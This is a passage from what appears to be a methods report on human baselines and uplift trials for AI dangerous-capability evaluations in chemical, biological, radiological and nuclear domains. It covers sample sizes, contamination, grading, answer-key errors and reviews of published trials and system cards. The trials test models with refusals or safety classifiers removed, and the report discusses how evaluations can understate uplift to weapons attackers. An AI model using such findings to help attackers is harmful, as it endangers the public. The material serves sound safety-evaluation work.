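A threshold can specify a 2021 baseline, but evaluators can only recruit participants from today's population. Someone who qualifies as a novice in 2026 may have spent several years asking chatbots about science, and taking AI away for the day of the test doesn't remove what that person learned from it. Other participants may have become worse at searching because AI usually does it for them. The measured baseline could therefore be higher or lower than it would have been in 2021.

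Participants are also more likely to break the rules as AI becomes easier to access. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger concern in these studies than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. If today's search-only novices average 25 instead of 20 for any reason, the fourth model's measured uplift is 19 points instead of 24.

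The best time to measure a baseline is before people's habits change. Evaluators should keep the task, the participants' answers and the marking instructions as well as the average score. Later graders can mark a sample of old answers mixed with new ones, without knowing which are which. If answers that earned 20 in 2024 now earn 24, the graders have become more generous, and evaluators can correct for it. The task also has to stay secret, or later participants and models may have seen it.

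Storing old AI models solves part of the problem. An evaluator who has the exact 2023 model can rerun automated tests on it or give it to a new control group. Without a stored copy, the comparison may change without warning. Another interviewee described a model that could install and run software when the researchers began planning their study but later refused more often, and they could no longer use the earlier version. The experts suggested that companies guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label every version clearly, and give researchers secure access to old versions without releasing them publicly.

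Storing a model doesn't preserve how skilled its users were at the time, a limitation that would also apply to the archive of dated models that some scholars want for the patent office. People in 2026 may get better results from a 2023 model than people did in 2023 because they have learned how to question it. If novices averaged 26 with the model then and 30 now, the fourth model's measured gain over it would fall from 18 points to 14 in a new trial. The software around the model matters too. OpenAI treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on its abilities because methods of using models keep improving, and the same applies to an old model in a comparison group. The evaluator should store the search tools, settings and instructions along with the model, and state whether participants may use newer techniques.

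Evaluators can also link studies by comparing each new model with the previous one and adding up the differences. This avoids recreating the original control group, but it misses improvement between trials. Suppose the control group in the first trial averages 20 and novices with the first model average 26. A year later, novices average 29 with the same model and 35 with the second. Each trial finds 6 points of uplift, for a total of 12, but novices are now 15 points above the original control group. The missing 3 points come from people getting better at using the first model. Uncertainty also accumulates, so the interval around the sum of four equally precise, independent differences is twice as wide as the interval around one.

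### Three numbers to report

Developers should report how well people perform with the model, how much it adds to the tools of a fixed date, and how much it adds to the tools people have now. The combination is more informative than any of the numbers alone:

| Situation | Score with the model | Uplift from the fixed date | Uplift over current tools | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small steps | 44 | 24 | 6 | Stronger safeguards, on earlier models as well |
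| One large step | 44 | 24 | 24 | Stronger safeguards, mainly on this model |
| Both groups succeed because of earlier AI | 94 | 74 | 2 | Safeguards across the industry and defences outside AI |
| Both groups succeed, and would without AI | 94 | 4 | 2 | A harder test, or controls on materials and equipment |

For the fourth model, the developer might write that novices using it averaged 44 out of 100, 24 points more than novices with search and no AI in March 2024 and 6 more than novices with the best model they could obtain in November 2026. The developer should give an interval for each difference and say whether it measured the March 2024 group at the time or recreated it later.

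The fixed-date result should determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. The developer can then use the current result to choose a response, provided that result counts only tools that attackers can actually use and that the developer cannot withdraw.

A developer may have good reason to change the fixed date, such as when the old control group has become impossible to approximate. OpenAI can decide whether to keep or replace the 2021 date as it revises its Preparedness Framework, a revision Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In the example, moving the starting point to the third model would reduce the fourth model's uplift from 24 points to 6. A developer that changes its date should report results under both dates for several releases, and should not remove any safeguard because of the change alone.

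## Recruiting, testing and reporting the human comparison

A human baseline can be misleading even when the evaluator has specified the people, their skill, their tools and the date. The evaluator might recruit too few people, give them little reason to try, or grade their work against a wrong answer key. Published reports often omit the details readers need to check for these problems.

### What reports leave out

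In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to set out how to design, run and report a human baseline. They condensed this advice into a checklist and used it to review 115 human baselines.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, took up much of this advice in a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They cite Wei and colleagues for these points:

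- Define the level of human skill behind phrases such as "above human average".
- Calculate the sample size in advance, because small samples give noisy baselines.
- Watch for recruitment methods that favour an unusual group.
- Adapt the test to people where necessary, and disclose any shortening.
- Give people suitable time and tools, and a reason to do well.
- Report comparable statistics for people and models, with the uncertainty in each.

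Reports often omit even the simplest of these details. *HumanVQA* (2026), a more recent audit, covers 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Of these, 49 have a human baseline and 47 give it a numerical score, but only one states a time limit. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds per question or an hour. These benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities, but an expert baseline in one that did would be almost impossible to interpret without a stated time limit.

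*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025 also often left out important details of how human graders had judged the text, even though the review gave credit for any mention of a detail.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM sets a minimum for each item and a higher standard for full credit. Its requirements for human baselines and human grading are the most relevant here:

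| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Human scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and time actually spent |
| Graders | Qualifications, affiliation, and whether grading was blind | Number, recruitment, and how they settled disagreements |
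| Agreement between graders | Whether it was high | A statistic |
| Answer key | Who wrote it, or which benchmark it came from | Quality checks, and treatment of ambiguous questions |

A developer that uses no human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer share it with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

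STREAM grades only the reporting of an evaluation, so a developer could test five unmotivated experts, disclose this, and get full credit. The disclosure would still be useful because readers would know to ignore the baseline. Even the standard's own example text describes 15 experts who average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a model that scored 55% or 70% could not be clearly distinguished from experts like these.

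STREAM's criteria cover question sets and other benchmarks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to use a model, from choosing a single main outcome in advance to sharing the data afterwards. No one has yet tested whether following all 33 produces better studies, but most of the guidelines come from fields with long experience of trials.

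### Recruiting and screening

Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees used convenience samples, recruited through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. In a randomised trial, this limits whom the result describes, but the comparison is still fair because participants are randomly assigned to use the model or not. An expert baseline involves no random assignment, so if all the experts come from one laboratory, the baseline measures only how well that laboratory's experts perform.

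Screening should include a skills test as well as questions about participants' backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues classified participants as novices based on self-reported backgrounds, which is quick but misses relevant experience that people forget or hide. The randomised-trial guidelines recommend a short test before assigning participants to groups, and the evaluator can use the results to balance the groups by skill as well as by experience with AI.

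Such a test also saves money. If its scores correlate at 0.6 with scores on the main task, adjusting for them removes 36% of the variance between people, so the trial needs about 36% fewer participants.

The people who run the study should not control which group each participant joins. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, and most of the staff never knew the assignments.

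### Pay, time and practice

Experts who are paid a flat fee for a tedious test may stop trying, which lowers the baseline and makes the model look better. In STREAM's example text, experts earn $200 an hour, with bonuses of up to $200 for high scores. In an uplift trial, however, bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat by secretly using AI. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people on their written tasks by the hour, without bonuses, and argued that this left those participants with little to gain from cheating.

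An evaluator who supervises the room and controls the devices can safely pay bonuses. If participants work at home, hourly pay is safer, though they may then try less hard than an attacker would.

Both groups in a trial should get the same time, instructions and layout. The guidelines suggest giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled, so that better software doesn't count as help from the model.

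Equal treatment is harder to define when the model takes the test itself. Zhang and colleagues' experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which hardly constrains a model that answers in seconds. The number of attempts matters more. Suppose a person and a model each have a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. If the person answers once but the model gets five independent attempts and the evaluator keeps the best, the model's success rate rises to 92%. The evaluator should compare the first attempts of each, and report the model's best of five separately as a measure of what a persistent user could get.

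People also need practice with the tools before the timed test begins, or the test will partly measure how fast they learn the software. The laboratory trial gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups. If only the model group had received the training, the trial would have measured the combined effect of the model and the training.

### How many people a trial needs

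A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the outcome is simply whether a novice completes the task, and the evaluator wants 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate requirement is:

**People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 20% to 35%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 135 people per group.

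The studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median of 110 participants in total. Split equally, that is 55 per group:

| True success rates | People per group for 80% power | Power with 55 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% without the model, 35% with it | About 135 | About 43% |
| 5% without the model, 10% with it | About 430 | About 17% |

A typical study would therefore miss the larger effect more often than not. Doubling a 5% success rate is even harder to detect, because it changes the outcome for only one person in 20. Detecting it would take about 860 people in total, and only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000. Some of the others may have needed fewer people because they used graded scores, which contain more information than a pass or fail result.

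Asking each person more questions adds less precision than getting the same number of extra answers from new people, because someone who does well on one question tends to do well on the next. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, then 200 answers from ten people, 20 each, estimate a group's average about as precisely as 42 answers from 42 different people.

The guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the requirements to about 230 and 730 people per group. The stricter level makes sense for science, where a false discovery can mislead a young field for years, but it is a poor rule for deciding on safeguards because it makes a real danger easier to miss. With 55 people per group, the chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 35% would fall from 43% to about 15%. A developer could follow the guideline when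 publishing its findings but should not wait for that level of proof before protecting a model.

Sample size calculations also depend on guesses about how hard the task is. The laboratory trial's designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main sequence of tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Only about 5% to 7% of each group finished, which left the trial with about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The designers had run pilot tests and consulted experts, but novices found the work much harder than either had suggested. A trial that records which intermediate steps people complete still has something to measure if hardly anyone finishes.

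### Why "no significant uplift" can mislead

Suppose a developer tests 20 novices with a model and 20 without it. Seven (35%) succeed with the model and four (20%) without it. The difference is not statistically significant, and the developer reports "no significant uplift".

The best estimate of the difference is a rise of 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −12 to +42. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that slightly lowers novices' success rate and with one that triples it. With 140 people per group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 5 to 25 points, and the developer would have to report uplift.

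Even if every participant fails, a small trial can leave the true success rate uncertain. If none of ten novices completes a task, the true rate could still be 26%, because at that rate all ten would fail about one time in 20.

To support a claim that uplift is small, the evaluator should choose the largest acceptable effect in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the limit is 10 percentage points and the true success rate is 20% in both groups, the trial would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point rise. Showing that uplift is small therefore takes more participants than detecting a large effect, and few developers have run trials big enough to do it.

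Small trials can also produce inflated estimates of an effect. With 55 people per group and a 20% success rate among the controls, only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more is statistically significant. If the true effect is 15 points, a trial of this size will tend to produce either a non-significant result or an overestimate.

### People who drop out

Novices who get stuck are more likely to leave, and they may get stuck more often without the model. Suppose 100 people start in each group, and 20 succeed without the model and 35 with it. If 40 unsuccessful people leave the control group and 10 leave the model group, the success rates among those who stay are 33% and 39%. Excluding the dropouts cuts the measured uplift from 15 percentage points to 6.

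The standard way to handle dropouts is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. The laboratory trial's main analysis included all 153 participants, even the 25 it classed as not completing the study because they left early or missed too many sessions. A second analysis covered only the 128 who attended regularly. Counting dropouts as failures is reasonable when the outcome is finishing the task, although someone who left for a new job might have succeeded had they stayed. Publishing how many people left each group, and why, lets readers judge how much this matters.

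### Controls who use AI anyway

Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which control participants use forbidden AI, from spillover, in which they pick up its advice from people in the group allowed to use it. Both usually raise the control group's score, which makes the model look less helpful than it is.

If everyone who uses AI gains equally, the effect is easy to calculate:

**Measured uplift = true uplift × (share of model group using AI − share of control group using AI)**

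If the true uplift is 15 points, everyone in the model group uses the model, and 20% of controls secretly use it too, the trial measures an uplift of 12 points. It would also need about 220 people per group instead of 135 to keep 80% power. People in the model group who ignore the model also dilute the result. If only 90% of that group uses the model and 20% of controls still do, the measured uplift falls to 10.5 points.

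Preventing controls from getting AI help is better than correcting for it afterwards. In the laboratory trial, the researchers supplied laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, and blocked email and messaging. Controls could read online forums but not post questions. The two groups worked in separate spaces, which limited spillover. But these measures covered only study hours. For the rest of the eight weeks, the researchers had to rely on participants to obey a ban on research at home.

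Zhang and colleagues had controls use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and logged every use of the models on their own platform. They acknowledge they could not rule out that participants used models elsewhere. They also gave the question sets code names to make cheating harder, but a few participants still found some of the published questions online.

Evaluators can also ask participants whether they broke the rules. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty period after the study, in which participants can admit this without penalty. In the laboratory trial's exit survey, four of the 76 controls said they had occasionally used AI. Even if all four had gained the full benefit of AI, they would have reduced the measured uplift by only about 5%, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

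Some interviewees would exclude people who admit to cheating, but if the most determined controls are the ones who cheat, removing them leaves a weaker group and exaggerates uplift. Under the guidelines, evaluators keep everyone in the main analysis and estimate the effect of actual use separately. The simplest method is to divide the measured uplift by the difference in use between the groups. In the example, 10.5 ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) gives the true uplift of 15 points. The laboratory trial's researchers repeated their analysis without the four controls and reached the same conclusions.

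### Grading without knowing the group

A grader who knows that an answer came from the model group may mark it generously or harshly, which biases the uplift estimate. In the laboratory trial, two couriers who had no other role in judging the results collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together before anyone assessed it.

Written answers are harder to disguise, because AI-assisted text may be longer and more polished. Graders can check each answer against a list of specific steps instead of scoring their overall impression, and participants can submit answers in a fixed format. The evaluator can also ask graders to guess which group each answer came from. If they are right 80% of the time, the grading was not blind in practice.

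At least two people should grade each answer independently. The guidelines suggest an agreement score above 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Random disagreement makes an effect harder to detect, so a trial with a grading reliability of 0.70 needs about 43% more people than one with perfectly reliable grading. Graders who agree can still be wrong if they share a mistaken answer key.

### When the answer key is wrong

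*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, for which experts supplied both the problems and the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made several errors. When the researchers took these cases back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers in all these cases proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

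Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. That is a small concern here, because the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, and a model and an expert are unlikely to reach the same wrong number independently. On a multiple-choice test, a model can easily match a wrong answer in the key by chance, so evaluators should also recheck a sample of the answers marked right.

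Other tests have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six benchmarks by physicists. On the three that used published exercises, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures and blamed the model for only four. The rest came from faulty questions, answer keys or marking. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

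Some of the score increases after the audit are hard to interpret because Ansari and colleagues also removed questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The comparison is clearest for a test of condensed matter physics, where they kept 49 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grading method throughout. The model's score on that test rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

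Errors in the answer key give false reassurance in a dangerous capability evaluation. If the key is wrong for a fifth of the questions and nobody gets credit on them, true average scores of 20 without the model and 35 with it become 16 and 28, and measured uplift falls from 15 points to 12. A wrong key also lowers the expert baseline, so the evaluator has to mark everyone's answers again, because correcting only the model's score would exaggerate its lead over the experts.

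It is better to find the errors before the test. Two specialists who have not seen the answer key can solve each question independently, and the evaluator can repair or drop any question on which they disagree with each other or with the key. This costs more as the questions get harder. For the hardest ones, a strong AI model may now be a useful extra checker, provided it isn't the model under test.

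### A specimen baseline statement

A good report states the comparison in one place, so that nobody has to reconstruct it from footnotes. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to publish results for people alone, the model alone and people with the model, each with a confidence interval. The statement below uses invented figures and leaves the full eligibility rule, task and answer key to an annex:

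1. Participants were 280 adults with one to four college courses in microbiology, cell biology or genetics and no further training in the life sciences, recruited through public advertisements in two cities.
2. In November 2026, an independent statistician randomly assigned 140 to web search without AI answers and 140 to the same search plus the tested model, with its refusals removed.
3. Everyone received four hours of AI training before assignment, then worked alone for eight hours under the same instructions, at $40 an hour with no bonus.
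4. Two specialists graded each plan without knowing its group (agreement 0.81), using a key that two outside experts had checked.
5. Seven controls admitted using AI, and 22 people left early (13 controls and nine with the model). The main analysis keeps all of them in their assigned groups and counts those who left as failures.
6. The task was completed by 28 of 140 controls (20%, 95% interval 14% to 27%) and 49 of 140 people with the model (35%, 28% to 43%). The model alone succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts (42% to 62%).
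7. Uplift was 15 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 25), and the trial had about 80% power to detect an effect of that size.
8. The result applies to novices of this kind on this planning task. It does not show how they would perform in a laboratory, how they compare with experts, or what the model adds to other AI tools.

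## What published trials show when their baselines are compared

The published trials differ on almost every item in that statement, and their headline results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues report that access to AI models made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that AI access did not significantly change how many novices completed the main laboratory tasks. Both studies used models from 2025 and a control group with internet access but no AI.

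The table below includes two trials not yet discussed in this report. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Anthropic tested uplift to biologists with PhD-level training and published the results in April 2026 in the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). The first three rows rely on a summary of earlier work by Gupta and colleagues.

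| Trial | People | Tools compared | Models | Expert standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet with or without a model | Summer 2023 | None listed | No significant difference in the plans' viability (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Internet with or without a model | GPT-4 and a research version | Experts took part | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
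| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 novices per group | With or without a model | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | None listed | 2.53 and 1.70 times the control score, no interval listed |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 people with no laboratory experience | Internet with or without a model | ChatGPT o1 | None | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt with the model, 1 of 5 without |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 people with at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience | Internet with or without models | June to August 2025 | None | 5.2% completed the main tasks with models, 6.6% without (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
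| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet with or without models | 2025 | Experts with the internet but no AI | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices | A model, or a search engine | Unnamed pre-release model | Instruction at the level of a teacher with a PhD | Material uplift in one domain of four |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 PhD-level biologists | Internet, an older model or a newer one | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A maximum number of critical errors | 4.3 critical errors with the newer model, 6.6 with the older |

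### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

RAND, a US research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. But a trial with seven or eight teams on each side can reliably detect only a gap of about one and a half standard deviations or more, roughly the distance between an average team and one in the top 7%. Because the trial tested teams, it is also weak evidence about a person working alone.

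OpenAI's study included both experts and students, as few later studies have, so it could estimate uplift at two levels of skill. The results are best read as showing mild uplift, which was no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. This correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result has to be significant at 0.5% instead of 5%, and a modest effect is easy to miss. Small groups add to this problem, and an even split would have left only 25 people in each of the four groups.

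Anthropic ran its own trial with 30 experts in 2024 and found no significant uplift from Claude 3. A year later, its novices using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

If the two 2025 ratios share a control group, dividing one by the other shows that the Opus group scored about one and a half times as high as the Sonnet group. With eight to ten people in each group, one or two unusually able participants could account for much of that difference.

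### Similar models at a desk and in a laboratory

Ten of Zhang and colleagues' 57 novices had no science background. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. They did the coding and longer problem-solving tasks, usually one each. The results on written questions therefore depend on ten people, however many questions they answered.

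Novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight task sets. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test of knowledge about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI.

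These comparisons support a narrower claim than "AI turns novices into experts", because the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time. Much of the novices' performance also came directly from the models. In molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices who could consult several models, so those novices had access to better answers than the ones they submitted.

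On one set, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that people add something on less structured tasks. But some participants had found questions from this set and one other online, which may partly explain the novices' lead over the model.

The novices in the laboratory trial used similar models, with the safety classifiers turned off, but had to do the work by hand over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both the baseline and the uplift, which is a good reason not to replace a control group with expert forecasts.

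Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. On one component task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but that analysis leaves out dropouts, which can bias the comparison. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

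The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They estimated about an 85% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, "probably a modest benefit" describes the evidence better than "no uplift".

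The control group's tools may also have affected the result. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what a healthy sample looks like, and both groups had access to these videos. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

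Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten people a simpler, three-day laboratory task. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

The results after a second attempt are harder to use. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that 60% of the control group and 80% of the AI group succeeded, but they also report that one control participant succeeded at first and one more on the second attempt, a total of 40%, not 60%. By then, specialists had helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group had a human adviser as well as the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in a smaller laboratory trial with eight people in 2025.

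### Expert-level plans without material uplift

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these trials and covered all four types of weapon. One group of novices wrote plans with a search engine and revised them on a second day with the model. A second group had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start.

| Domain | Search engine, then model | Search engine only | Model from the start | Plans written or revised with the model | Rated expert level | Material uplift |
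|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 91 | 26% | No |

The groups add up to 531 people, although the paper gives the total as 527. The paper also lists 46 technical and 32 operational specialists as graders, which makes 78, but its conclusion gives 67. The two grader counts would agree if the same 11 people graded both the radiological and nuclear plans, and the paper notes that those two panels largely overlapped.

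Graders gave an expert-level rating to nearly the same share of the chemical and radiological plans that people wrote or revised with the model, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. These results can differ because uplift also depends on the plans written without the model.

The published share of 69% is consistent with the model making either a small or a very large difference to the quality of instruction. If graders would also have rated 63% of the unassisted chemical plans as expert level, the model raised the share by only six percentage points, and the 69% mostly reflects what novices can do with a search engine. If graders would have rated only 10% of the unassisted plans that highly, the model raised the share by 59 points. If the graders did rate the unassisted plans on the same scale, publishing those ratings would show which case is closer to the truth.

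The ratings also measure different qualities. The expert-level rating covers the accuracy, clarity and depth of the instruction. For uplift, graders scored each phase of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and estimated whether the whole plan would work. A novice given a clear and accurate explanation can still write an unrealistic plan.

Material uplift was also much harder to reach. It required a gain on at least one measure that was at least 10% of the scale and statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The gain had to meet both conditions for plans written from scratch with the model and also for revised plans. A model that added 15 points to new plans and 4 to revised ones would therefore not qualify, even though many attackers would start from scratch. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science.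 In at least one domain, new and revised plans changed significantly in opposite directions.

The test on revised plans has a weakness that could instead overstate the model's effect. Participants had four extra hours to revise their plans, and no group did so without the model. If people would have improved their plans by 6 points just by returning to them the next day, only 6 points of a measured 12-point gain would come from the model. A control group that revised its plans on a second day with only the search engine would have separated the two effects. The comparison between new plans doesn't have this problem, so requiring a positive result on both tests gives some protection against a false alarm.

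Gupta and colleagues used a third kind of baseline, the record of real plots. They compared it with graders' estimates of success to judge whether the plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. In the chemical domain, attackers had used the weapon in 214 of 387 known plots, so the threshold was 55%. In the radiological domain, they had done so in 3 of 42, so the threshold was 7%.

Graders gave the AI-assisted plans an average chance of success of 11% in the chemical domain and 23% in the radiological one. Only the radiological plans passed, but if the two domains' bars had been swapped, only the chemical plans would have. Part of the difference between the domains therefore comes from the historical cases behind the bars, which number as few as three. The test also leaves out the unassisted plans, so it measures how dangerous the AI-assisted plans look, not how much the model contributed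 to them.

The radiological result is the strongest evidence of uplift in the study, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as slightly above the threshold. The other three results show that the model did not meet a demanding definition of uplift, though it may still have provided some.

### Experts and novices in the 2026 system cards

Trials of novices are becoming less informative about the newest models, because developers now assume those models can help people with basic training and apply strong safeguards for that reason. The harder question in 2026 is how much those models help experts.

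Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees. Gupta and colleagues' biological trial excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree, so it doesn't cover the most capable people whom the threshold describes.

The upper threshold, for new kinds of weapon, has changed from uplift to expert equivalence. Under the April definition, a model reached it by significantly helping threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met a literal reading of this definition, because they made such teams more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. By September, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 was using the current definition, which requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist.

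The change matters because a model can help experts a great deal without replacing the best of them. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the upper threshold, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That description comes close to meeting the April wording, but a model could fit it and still fall short of the September wording, since a team might work much faster and still need the specialist. Anthropic sensibly restricted access to Mythos 5's research biology capabilities anyway.

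Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and that it could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

#### A trial with PhD-level biologists

In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview. Graders counted the critical errors in each protocol, out of a possible 18. Any one of these errors would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6.

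Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group produced significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. This is good evidence of uplift to trained scientists, though a baseline of six people is very uncertain. The result does not show that the biologists could have carried out the work, since even the best protocol contained two critical errors.

The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors over five attempts, about the same as the biologists who used it. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, people added little to the model's performance. If that holds in larger trials, trained biologists in such comparisons are mainly passing on the model's answers, and less qualified people might do almost as well.

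In an earlier trial, biologists with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than those with Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The extra day, chance or a difference between the participants could explain why the newer model appears worse.

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to ten PhD-level biologists in a second planning task that had no control group. Graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. They could judge whether the plans were good, but they had to guess how much the model had improved them because they had no plans from similar biologists working without it.

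#### Experts' ratings and teams of generalists

For both Mythos models, Anthropic also asked specialists to rate uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means that the model is comparable to a junior specialist with one or two years' experience, 3 to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading expert, but 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time. The scale therefore mixes uplift with expert equivalence, and a specialist could reasonably give either 0 or 3 to a knowledgeable model that saves no time.

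Biology specialists gave both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, and none gave either model a 4. Of three chemistry specialists who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. A median would hide that disagreement, so Anthropic was right to publish the individual ratings.

In September, Anthropic reported an exercise on a defensive agricultural problem. Five biologists, two specialists in the subject and three generalists, each worked with someone skilled at using language models. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

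Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, but the exercise had no teams working without the model, which it would have needed to establish this. Suppose that with the model, generalists scored 60 and specialists scored 65. If generalists would have scored 40 and specialists 60 without it, the model narrowed the gap from 20 points to 5. If generalists would have scored 55 and specialists 60, the model raised both scores by 5 points and left the gap unchanged. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the software developers in METR's study did.

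A separate comparison used 57 people from the US job market as a baseline for a computational biology task. Mythos Preview's average score was above their 75th percentile but below their top score. Dyno Therapeutics, which ran the evaluation, had been testing people since 2018, so the baseline combines results from years when the available software was very different. Separate percentiles for people tested before and after 2023 would show whether this affects the comparison.

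#### OpenAI and Google

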